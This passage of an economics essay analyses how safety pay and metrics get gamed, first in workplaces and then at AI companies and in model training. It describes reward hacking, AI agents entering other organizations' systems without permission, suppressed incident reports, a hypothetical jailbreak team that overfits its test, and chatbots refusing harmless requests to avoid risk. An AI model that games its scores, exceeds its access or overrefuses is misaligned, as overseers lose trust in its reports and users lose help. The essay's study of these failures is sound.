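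Small rewards may be enough, because workers value recognition as well as money. Houette and Mueller-Hirth conducted 41 interviews at eight sites in Oman, Malaysia and Mexico. One oil and gas contractor ran all the sites and used workers' hazard cards to help choose whom to reward. Employees valued recognition and signs that the company cared. Migrant workers in the Middle East liked certificates because they might help them get their next job. A company employee was present at every site, which may have discouraged criticism.

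If the employer pays for each card, workers have a reason to report trivial hazards, split one hazard into several, or leave a loose rail unfixed until they can claim the reward for reporting it. The mines avoided some of this by rewarding only the suggestions they adopted. That requires someone to decide which suggestions are worth adopting, and workers may stop making suggestions if they think the decisions are unfair.

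Reports are also hard to interpret. Twice as many hazard cards could mean that a site has become more dangerous or that its workers have become more willing to speak up. An employer that rewards workers for filing cards should not tie their manager's bonus to having few recorded hazards, because the manager would then have reason to discourage the cards.

### Several measures and a judge

It is harder to fake an improvement in several measures than in one. A miner who hid an injury could keep the injury count down, but a damaged truck still needed repair. An employer who compares injuries, equipment damage and the results of unannounced inspections can look more closely when one improves and the others don't.

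A formula that adds the measures together loses some of this advantage, because people can concentrate on the easiest one. A supervisor or committee can instead weigh them and consider facts that the formula omits. Transocean's pay committee did this when it cut the executives' safety payout after the deaths on the Deepwater Horizon. The energy company used a less formal version, immediately recognising behaviour that reflected its values, including safety, with anything from a thank-you to shopping vouchers.

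Basing pay on judgement allows favouritism, and people may spend time on impressing the judge instead of on safety. A judge may also blame a careful crew for an unlucky accident, or praise a careless crew that has been lucky so far. If the roofers' foreman earns a safety bonus too, he has a reason to believe that a roofer with a taped finger hurt it away from work.

### Measurement by someone with no stake in the result

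At the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants, the contractor that earned the safety bonuses also employed the man who classified the injuries. Having someone who doesn't work for the contractor classify them should make the records more accurate. An experiment on industrial pollution in India tested a similar reform.

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing the client. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors probably weren't taking all the required measurements.

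Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid all the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so a plant could no longer reward a favourable report by hiring the auditor again. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

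Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The results for airborne particles show how auditors had been misreporting. Each figure is the share of readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

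Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while re-checks showed that 59 percent did. The false figures bunched just below the limit, as they did with China's death ceilings. Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the rules, not only from better auditors.

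The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and among the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they have good reason to believe those readings were genuine.

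The worst polluters probably had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten. Accurate reports might have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new system when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay helped, but no randomly chosen group of auditors continued without it for comparison. Accuracy pay can also create its own distortion. The formula averaged errors across pollutants, so an auditor who reported one too high and another too low could still appear accurate.

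The same problem arises wherever the organization that earns a safety bonus also controls the records, and auditors of AI companies can face a similar conflict. An employer could let its insurer choose a clinic to classify injuries, pay the clinic the same whatever it decides, and have a second doctor re-check some cases. But the clinic can't classify injuries it never sees, so independent measurement is better at preventing managers from reclassifying injuries than at preventing workers from hiding them. It also costs money, though re-checking only a random sample, as the researchers did in Gujarat, can keep the cost down.

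### Cooperation without a bonus

An employer may also be able to reduce accidents without paying anyone for safety. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* describes an experiment with 12,761 Chilean firms of up to 50 workers, run with the country's largest workplace safety organization. The organization's experts had visited each firm and sent its manager a long safety plan that was hard to understand.

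A month after the visit, the researchers sent a random selection of the managers a letter about the importance of teamwork in safety, along with 20 pamphlets to share with their workers. The pamphlets told workers that their manager had a safety plan, described the main dangers at their firm and suggested precautions. The researchers hoped to give managers and workers the same information and a reason to cooperate. A worker may not bother with training if he expects his manager to punish him for working more slowly, and a manager may not pay for training if she expects workers to ignore it.

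Firms that received the letter had 15 percent fewer accidents per worker than firms that didn't, and the effect lasted at least 15 months. Their workers took more safety training, and after a year their accidents were about 10 percent less severe. The comparison included firms whose managers may have thrown the pamphlets away, so the effect on firms that used them was probably larger.

These figures also came from recorded accidents, and Chilean firms have a reason to hide accidents because firms with more of them pay higher insurance premiums. But both groups had this incentive, and the letter added no reward for hiding accidents. The pamphlets might even have encouraged reporting by making workers more aware of safety, in which case the true reduction was greater than 15 percent.

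About one worker in 20 in Chile had an accident each year. At that rate, the letter and pamphlets would prevent roughly one accident every seven years in a firm with 20 workers. That is a modest gain for one firm, but the materials cost very little. The benefits were concentrated in firms that already had some safety practices, had few workers per supervisor and kept their workers for longer. The letter made no difference in firms with high turnover, perhaps because neither the firm nor its workers expected to gain much from cooperating.

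The experiment did not include a group that received bonuses, so it can't show that cooperation works better than pay. The mines reported a much larger fall in injuries, but they started with very poor safety records and had no comparison group. Pay and cooperation can also work together. The mines' stamp programs gave workers and supervisors a reason to talk about hazards and put both on the committees that judged suggestions.

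### When safety pay is most defensible

A bonus for low measured harm is easiest to defend when the harm is hard to conceal and common enough for the count to reflect careful work. Equipment damage at the mines met both conditions. Minor injuries are common but easy to hide, so a large bonus for having none is hard to justify unless someone independent can check the count. Explosions are too rare for this kind of bonus, so preventing them calls for process safety measures or deferred pay.

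The employer also has to give people the means to work safely. The mines already trained their workers and inspected their equipment, and the Chilean letter did little for firms that had few safety practices to build on. If a crew has no guardrails to fit, a bonus can't make up for that, and it mainly rewards workers for being lucky or not reporting injuries.

The roofers' employer could make much better use of the $1,535 or so that his no-injury bonus costs him in an average month. He could pay the crew $400 to fit guardrails and, if an inspector charges $250 a visit, spend $500 on two unannounced visits. That would leave about $635, or $79 per roofer, to reward the crew for the state of the site and for reporting hazards that the inspector confirms. None of that money would depend on whether a man reports a broken finger. The inspector could also check that the crew wets the tiles it cuts,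 which would not affect the injury count for twenty years.

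## AI companies and staff paid on safety metrics

An AI company could tie staff pay to many safety metrics, such as the share of attacks that get past a chatbot's safeguards or the number of incidents in a year. There is little public sign that any leading developer does so. A general web search and a news search on 4 December 2026 found none that did, but they could easily have missed a line in a long pay document. Private companies also don't have to publish executive pay as listed companies do, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares by late September 2026.

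### What companies disclose

The closest public example is a cybersecurity bonus at Microsoft. The company's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) describes a new Security category, which made up 10 percent of chief executive Satya Nadella's target cash bonus for the year to June 2025. The board scored him at 140 percent out of 200, so the category earned him $1.05 million of his $9.56 million bonus. It rewards protection against hackers and does not measure whether AI models behave safely.

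Microsoft's directors used judgement instead of a formula to score security. Their reasons included a security project that took the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, help for more than 700 rural hospitals, and measurable progress in areas such as detecting threats. They gave no count of break-ins. Hiding a breach would therefore improve the score less than it would under a formula, but directors may still give credit for a huge project that doesn't keep hackers out.

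Nadella had far more to gain from growth than from security. He also received stock awards with a target value of $50 million, and at that year's weights 35 percent of that, or $17.5 million, depended on revenue from Azure and similar cloud services, including AI services. That is 23 times the $750,000 he would have earned for a security score of exactly 100 percent. Xbox revenue had a weight of 15 percent in the same awards, or $7.5 million, which is 10 times the security amount. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*, reported that his total pay dipped to $90.6 million the next year on weaker Xbox revenue.

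Other listed companies that mention AI in executive pay mostly reward its use. In *AI in Incentive Plans*, Haggerty reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026, which American companies send shareholders before annual meetings. He found that 58 companies, or 2 percent, included AI in executives' incentives. About seven had an explicit AI measure, about 35 included AI in broader goals such as modernizing their technology, and about 16 considered it when judging an executive's individual performance. A few goals covered risk, and one organization expected an executive to set guidelines for AI use.

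One industrial company in the review replaced the ESG part of its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption and use, weighted at roughly 5 percent. ESG measures often include safety, but Haggerty does not say what this one contained. Batish and Gordon's *AI as a Performance Metric* gives further examples. Qorvo, a chipmaker, put a 20 percent weight on exploring and deploying AI tools, and Juniper Networks put 10 percent on a goal to win "the AI opportunity". Ralph Lauren planned to replace its citizenship and sustainability measures with AI ones.

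These goals are closer to pay for output than to pay for safety. An executive who earns a bonus for introducing an AI tool by December has less reason to spend November testing it. Haggerty worries that such a measure may reward companies for rolling out tools that nobody meaningfully uses.

### Equity for people who judge risk

Employees of AI companies commonly receive much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or similar rights that gain or lose value with the company. Equity rewards employees for whatever makes investors value the company more, which may include releasing a new model sooner, and it isn't tied to a safety measure. Some critics therefore want companies to pay risk evaluators, the staff who judge whether a model is safe to release, entirely in cash.

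Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million of equity in her company. Delaying a new model would cut the company's value by 10 percent, while releasing it carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that makes the shares worthless. If she recommends delay and the company follows her advice, she loses $200,000. If it releases the model, she loses $20,000 on average. She is better off financially with release unless the chance of such an accident is above 10 percent, however many people outside the company it would hurt. A fixed cash salary would not give her this stake in the decision.

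Defenders of equity reply that an evaluator's stake makes her more believable. If she gives up $200,000 to raise an alarm, her colleagues have good reason to think she means it. They may also listen more readily to someone paid like them than to someone whose separate pay marks her as an outsider. Supporters of cash answer that a company should act on an evaluator's evidence, not on how much money she gave up to present it. Few people on either side think companies already do this, so much of the disagreement is about whether evaluators are more likely to stay quiet or to speak up and be ignored.

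Replacing $600,000 of equity a year with cash for each of 50 evaluators would also cost the company $30 million a year, which a large developer could probably afford. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The executives who approve a release hold equity too, as do researchers whose informal opinions may count for more than the official report. Evaluators who used to do other jobs at the company may already own shares, and a cash salary wouldn't remove that stake unless they sold the shares.

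Another proposal is to pay evaluators a large prize if their warnings prove right. This would exclude people who can't afford to wait for the money. It would also fail to reward the best warnings, because if the company heeds one and prevents an accident, nobody can prove it would have happened.

Paying evaluators in cash may not by itself make them independent. Under the old system in Gujarat, the plants chose the auditors and paid them in cash, and the auditors reported false readings. An evaluator on a fixed salary still has a boss who decides whether to promote her.

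### Grades, audits and reputation

Public ratings can act like pay if customers, investors or officials respond to them, as with surgeons' published death rates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies in July 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts considered 37 indicators, including test scores, whistleblowing rules and the handling of incidents. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

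Some of the indicators are easier to improve than others. One is whether a company returns the institute's survey, which five of the nine did. Their answers may help outsiders judge them, but filling in a survey doesn't make a model safer. The institute also advises Mistral to improve its weak performance on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Mistral could do that by making its models safer in general, or by training them on material that resembles the tests.

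The index also gives companies mixed incentives to disclose incidents. One indicator covers whether companies report serious incidents and notify governments. Another covers harms their systems caused or allegedly caused, and how the companies responded. Revealing an incident might raise a company's score on the first indicator but lower it on the second.

It isn't clear how much the grades change what companies do. The July index was the fourth edition, and the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. The prospect of a bad grade evidently didn't prevent this, though the companies might have retreated further without it.

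A reputation for safety may also be worth money. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the two companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed capital before listing their shares, though this is an interpretation of their motives. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would wait until 2027 to list its shares because of safety concerns. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have had little reason to wait.

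Audits could make that reputation depend more on evidence. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- an internal team that tests those controls
- an independent external auditor
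- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty. It could still affect behaviour if managers expect a bad audit to reach directors who can cut managers' pay, as Transocean's directors did after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. But if companies can choose and replace their auditors, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as those in Gujarat had.

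### An invented team paid to stop attacks

A hypothetical company employs six engineers to protect its chatbot from attacks, meaning messages that try to trick it into giving help it should refuse. The company tests every version on the same 400 attacks. In January, 80 of them (20 percent) succeed. Each engineer will receive $30,000 if no more than 5 percent of the attacks succeed in December.

The company also keeps some figures that don't affect the bonus. Before the year began, outsiders wrote 800 attacks. The company randomly chose 400 for the engineers' test and hid the rest.

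| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Test attacks that succeed | 20% | 4.5% |
| Hidden attacks that succeed | 20% | 17% |
| Average wait before the engineers examine an attack reported by a user | 2 days | 9 days |
| Harmless requests that the chatbot refuses | 2% | 11% |

The engineers earn their bonuses. All the figures here are made up, and the explanations that follow are inferences from how people in other jobs have responded to similar pay. They do not describe known events at any AI company.

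Most of the improvement applies only to the test. The two sets of attacks began equally hard, but the success rate fell by 15.5 percentage points on the set that counted and by only 3 on the hidden set. The engineers probably taught the chatbot to recognize the attacks that counted. The longer delay in handling user reports suggests effort shifting, because the engineers seem to have taken time from work that earned no bonus. But the delay could also have grown because users sent in more reports. If a similar team without a bonus had as many reports and still dealt with them in two days, effort shifting would be the more likely explanation.

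Report suppression could happen during grading. Sometimes the chatbot refuses a request but still gives half of the dangerous instructions. If the engineers grade the replies themselves, they have a reason to count that as a refusal, especially when they are one or two attacks over the limit. Outsiders could grade the same replies without knowing the engineers' decisions. If the engineers counted 18 successful attacks in December and the outsiders counted 31, the rate by the outsiders' count would be 7.75 percent, too high for the bonus. The outsiders should also grade January's replies, in case the engineers had always been lenient.

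An engineer who discovers a new kind of attack in November may also keep it to herself until January because she fears her manager will add it to the test. A jump in reports of new attacks just after the bonus date every year would be a sign of this.

The bonus also favours quick results over the prevention of rare disasters, because every attack counts the same. Suppose 390 of the test attacks are meant to elicit insults or poor medical advice, and ten are meant to elicit instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. The engineers cut the number of successful attacks from 80 to 18, and all 62 they blocked could have been minor. Blocking the ten dangerous ones might take months and would lower the rate by 2.5 points at most. Listing the results by severity would show whether the engineers had left the dangerous attacks until last. They may also have relied on a filter for certain phrases,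 which would be enough for the December test but easy to get around later. The company could check by having outsiders reword the attacks.

Risk avoidance might begin when the company asks the team to protect a new AI agent that makes payments for customers. The agent is easier to attack than the chatbot, and its results would count towards next year's bonus. The engineers could claim they had no time and leave the job to a less experienced team. To detect this, the company would have to compare the projects the team accepted before and after the bonus began, adjusting for how hard each was to protect.

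The engineers could also avoid risk by making the chatbot refuse anything close to a dangerous subject. It would then turn away a chemistry student along with the attackers. The rise in refusals of harmless requests from 2 to 11 percent fits this explanation, though the company might have wanted a stricter chatbot for other reasons.

Even so, the bonus may have done some good, because fewer of the hidden attacks succeed than before. The company could get more from the bonus by basing it on results against hidden attacks that outsiders regularly replace, giving more weight to the dangerous ones, and reducing it when the chatbot refuses harmless requests.

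### Benchmarks and incident counts

A fixed benchmark can mislead even if nobody games it. More capable models may be better at recognizing disguised requests, so the rate of successful attacks might fall from 20 to 12 percent only because the company switched its chatbot to a more capable model. The company would then pay its safety engineers for an improvement that other people had made.

A company could check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability by running several models through both the benchmark and tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems. If the models rank almost the same on both, the benchmark may be measuring little more than general ability, and paying for a higher score would mostly reward progress that would have happened anyway. If the rankings differ, the benchmark measures something else, but not necessarily safety.

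A more capable AI system can also be more dangerous at the same safety score. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos, an Anthropic system, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working programs to exploit them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. If 4.5 percent of attacks succeed on both a system like this and a much weaker one, the two get the same score, but the stronger system is less safe because a successful attacker gets more dangerous help from it.

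Incident counts have a different weakness. They include only the incidents that companies detect and disclose. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents a year. One detects 16 and discloses them all, while the other detects six and discloses three. A bonus for a low count would reward the second company's managers for missing most incidents and not disclosing some of those they found.

Published counts of AI incidents are hard to compare for this reason. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an open-source software platform. WYSO reports that independent researchers later found more incidents involving rogue agents, and that they say OpenAI knew about these but kept quiet.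 Neither report links the incidents, or any silence about them, to anyone's pay.

A company could reward staff for finding incidents and reporting them promptly, rather than paying them for a low incident count. These rewards would need the same safeguards as rewards for hazard cards.

### Paying people to check an accurate AI

Many companies have people check an AI system's work before it is used, for example in content moderation and medical review. Paying these checkers for accurate results becomes more expensive as the AI improves, because when the AI is nearly always right, a checker who approves everything without looking is nearly always right too.

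Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse the problem with a mathematical model, building on earlier work by Bastani and Cachon. The AI gets a task wrong with probability p. The checker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and in the simplest version e is also her chance of catching an error. The final answer is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and she misses it, so the chance that it is right is:

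1 − p + p·e

Suppose the burden of her effort is worth ½e² dollars, she earns R dollars for each correct answer, and the AI gets a share p of tasks wrong. Extra effort raises her expected pay at a rate of R·p and her burden at a rate of e, so she stops where e = R·p. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer has to pay R = 0.8 ÷ p. That is $8 for each correct answer if the AI gets one task in ten wrong and $800 if it gets one in 1,000 wrong, though the burden of her effort is worth only 32 cents in both cases.

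Checking a random sample of her answers doesn't solve the problem, because if the employer verifies one answer in ten, the reward for each verified answer has to be ten times as large. Yin and colleagues prove that as the AI's error rate approaches zero, the cost of any scheme that rewards accuracy alone grows without limit. A more elaborate scheme might slow the growth but couldn't stop it.

The result depends on the assumption that a checker's pay can't fall below zero. In the example with one error in 1,000, the employer could get the same effort by fining the checker $800 for each wrong answer. At an effort of 0.8 she would give a wrong answer once in 5,000 tasks, so the fines would average 16 cents a task. A payment of 48 cents a task would cover the fines and her effort. But somebody who earns 48 cents a task can't pay an $800 fine, and few people would accept a job with that risk.

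The checker in the model also cares only about money and effort. Real checkers may want to do the job properly or fear losing it, so their effort may not collapse as the model predicts. But it's hard to stay alert for a mistake that appears once in 1,000 tasks.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI give a wrong answer in a small share of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks, and pay the checker a bonus for each of these errors she corrects. She doesn't know which tasks these are, so she has to check them all. If the employer plants errors in 5 percent of tasks and pays $16 per correction, her effort is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8.

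| AI error rate | Reward needed for each correct answer | Average cost per task with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $8 | $0.64 |
| 1 in 100 | $80 | $0.64 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $800 | $0.64 |

The cost stays the same because her chance of earning the bonus depends on how many errors the employer plants, not how many the AI makes. The figures exclude any basic wage and the cost of preparing the planted errors.

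Yin and colleagues tried the scheme on data from an election survey and a protein study, and estimated that it would cut the cost of reaching a given statistical precision by roughly 70 to 80 percent. They simulated the checkers, so the checkers' behavior matched the model's assumptions exactly. Real people might be less predictable, particularly if they resent the employer for deliberately misleading them.

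The planted errors also have to look like real ones, because a checker who can spot them easily will ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest altering some of the AI's answers or reusing mistakes people have caught before. Old mistakes are realistic, but there may be too few of them, and a newer model may make different ones. The employer also has to remove any planted errors the checker misses, before they do harm.

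The bonus can also shift effort toward the kinds of error the employer plants, because people earn it by catching those. Someone who reviews an AI agent's actions for signs of hacking might catch every planted break-in and still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

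## AI agents rewarded on safety metrics

An AI company can also reward its models' behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model tries many answers and a person or program gives each one a score, called the training reward. The learning algorithm then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the reward depends on a safety measure, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, it works somewhat like safety pay, because whatever raises the score becomes more common whether or not it makes anyone safer.

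The best-known failure is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

### How a training reward differs from pay

A bonus appeals to what a worker already wants. A roofer who wants money, rest and healthy lungs decides whether another ladder check is worth the trouble. Training changes what a model tends to do, whether or not the model wants the reward or knows how the scoring works. If vague answers happen to get higher safety scores, training makes them more common, even if the model never tried to game the score.

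The effects also last longer in a model. The quality of the Fujian workers' work seemed to recover the day after their bonus ended, but a model's new behavior persists after training stops, even in conversations that nobody scores, and the company has to train it again to remove that behavior.

The bonus left the roofer's own reasons for doing safety work unchanged. A model's habits from earlier training play a similar role, but further training can overwrite them. Rewarding one behaviour may therefore weaken the model's tendency to do another, even when it has time for both.

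Some costs of incentive pay disappear when the worker is an AI model. A company doesn't have to compensate a model for uncertain rewards, so the part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula that reduces a bonus when luck affects the results no longer applies. Penalties also aren't limited by what the model can afford. A developer can deduct 800 points from a model's training reward, whereas a person who checks an AI's work can't pay an $800 fine.

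The premise about measurement still holds for AI agents, since a score leaves out much of what people care about. Tasks also still compete, though in a different way. A model doesn't get tired, but it has limited computation for each answer, and some goals conflict within a single decision. A chatbot that becomes quicker to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse more innocent ones. When two behaviours don't conflict, rewarding one may leave the other unchanged or improve it, as with the roofer's ladders and anchor points.

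### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a training reward to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every circumstance. Employers can't foresee everything, some terms cost too much to write, and courts can't verify others. AI designers face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard badly specified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to be blamed for breaking it or would feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over, because it has no equivalent of the law and custom that fill the gaps in her contract.

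One of their remedies, which comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom, is that a developer might reward a self-driving car less strongly for speed if courtesy to other drivers is hard to measure. Another is to reward a system for wider results. A program that labels photographs on a social network could lose points when the company gets bad publicity. That would cover mistakes nobody had foreseen, but a single label seldom affects publicity, so the program would learn from a very noisy signal. Their main proposal is to build systems that can work out what human norms require in a new situation.

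The argument assumes that a system has little to guide it beyond its stated reward. That fits the box-moving robot better than a modern chatbot, which has learned from human writing that people dislike broken vases. But a model that has learned a norm may still violate it, especially if training has rewarded violations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue by analogy and ran no experiment to test their proposals.

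### When optimization drives omitted goals to their minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent that keeps raising an incomplete score for as long as it can. In the model, people value several things that draw on a limited resource, and the score covers only some of them. More of each thing is always better and always uses more of the resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles at a final state, everything the score omits has fallen to its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could still reduce something omitted and use the freed resource to raise something the score includes.

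Their example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the score covers only the first two. Overall value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The table is based on an invented starting point and the assumption that none of the four can fall below zero.

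| Stage | Each scored goal | Each omitted goal | Score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, results improve as the score rises. A developer who checked the system midway would conclude that the score was working well. By the end, the score is at its highest and people are worse off than at the start.

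The loss in the table is limited because the omitted goals cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, but only if at least one omitted goal can fall far enough and pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, if each extra unit of a goal is worth less and less compared with what it uses up.

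The agent in the model never tires and places no value on what the score omits, whereas the roofer still cares about dust. Real training stops after a limited time, so the theorem describes where continued optimization leads, not how far any actual AI system has gone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with the recommendation example but don't test it on a trained system.

They also analyse two remedies. The agent could keep everything outside the score constant, but someone would have to know what those things are. Or people could keep revising the score, for example by adding community well-being once it had fallen to 5. In their model, revision is certain to help if the agent wastes nothing, the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often people check, and the score always covers what matters most at the time.

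A score can reward the right goal and still fail if it also rewards an intermediate step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can pursue a valuable goal or remain at an intermediate stage. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes 100 steps each time, an average of one point per step. If the designer mistakenly gives five points for every step spent at the intermediate stage, the agent does best by staying there. By the same logic, an agent that earns a little for each hazard report and a lot for each repair might only write reports. The paper's theorem concerns one constructed example, so it shows that a small mistake in the rewards can cause this failure, but not that such mistakes usually do.

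### Deriving reward hacking from limited evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They assume that good work has several aspects and that evaluators check only some of them. They also assume that the agent has limited effort to divide among these aspects, responds to the evaluation, and gives some weight to what its designers want. They prove that the agent puts less effort into the unchecked aspects than a perfect agent would, except in special cases where the two put in equal effort.

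Suppose an agent divides 100 units of computation between making a program work, which evaluators check, and making it secure, which they don't. Both matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the computation spent on it. The first column is the share of the agent's behaviour that the score drives, with the designers' real aims driving the rest.

| Share driven by the score | Effort on checked task | Effort on unchecked task | Total quality |
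|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

Wang and Huang call reward hacking inevitable under these assumptions, but they compare the agent with a perfect one. An agent could fall short of perfection and still be much better than it was before training. Their model also fixes the total effort, so more work on one task means less on another, whereas training might make the agent better at both.

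They propose an index to predict which aspects an agent will neglect. It divides the weight the agent gives an aspect by that aspect's true value. They claim that an index below 1 for a checked aspect means too little effort, but that isn't generally true. If the score slightly undervalued the checked task, with a weight of 0.8, the task's index in the middle row would be 0.9. The agent would still give that task 76 units instead of the ideal 50, because the agent neglects the other task even more.

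Their argument about agents that use tools, such as email and web browsers, is more useful. Each tool can go wrong by itself, and so can each pair of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 100 tools give 5,050. Evaluators who can check five things per tool would cover 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. In practice many pairs may hardly matter, so evaluators could miss a much larger share of the possible problems than of the actual harm.

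A developer might avoid counting pairs by judging the whole result with one score. Wang and Huang object that a single score controls only one dimension of quality. But they also represent what the designer wants as a single number, and an agent rewarded on exactly that number would divide its effort as the designer wants. A single score distorts effort when it leaves out or wrongly weighs something the designer cares about.

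Wang and Huang note that their theory fits two known habits of chatbots, flattering users and writing too much. Researchers had already documented both, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. They suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring whether its unchecked work gets worse, but they leave that experiment to others.

### Excessive refusal

A chatbot that refuses too many requests avoids risk much like a surgeon who turns away very sick patients. Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones.

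| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 900 | 18 | 90 |
| Requests handled correctly, out of 1,000 | 977 | 908 |

If the developer counts only refusals of harmful requests, the second model scores 98 to the first model's 95, and a model that refused every request would score a perfect 100. The second model makes three more correct refusals than the first but also 72 more wrong ones, or 24 for each extra harmful request it stops.

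The second model may still be the better choice if the harm it prevents is grave enough. Refusing to help twenty-four people with their chemistry homework may be justified if it stops one person from making a nerve agent, but not if it stops one rude joke. The developer has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and a score that counts only harmful requests includes no penalty for wrong refusals.

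The mix of requests in the test also makes wrong refusals look rarer than they would be in use. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, among a million requests the second model stops 30 more harmful ones and wrongly refuses 79,920 more harmless ones, or 2,664 for each extra harmful request it stops.

As with the engineers' bonus in the hypothetical example, a developer can correct the incentive by deducting points for wrong refusals. If each wrong refusal lost a model a tenth of a point, the first model would outscore the other by 93.2 to 89.

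### AI agents that fix safety failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, shows how researchers can guard against several of these problems and how some still occur. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, inventing facts, and giving in to jailbreaks (the attacks that the hypothetical engineers had to stop).

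Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train the small model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results. They were instructed to raise the scores but were not trained on them, which makes the score more like a target at work than a training reward.

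Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 40 to 70 percent, for example, would close half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting the hardest one. An agent that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but an overall score of zero.

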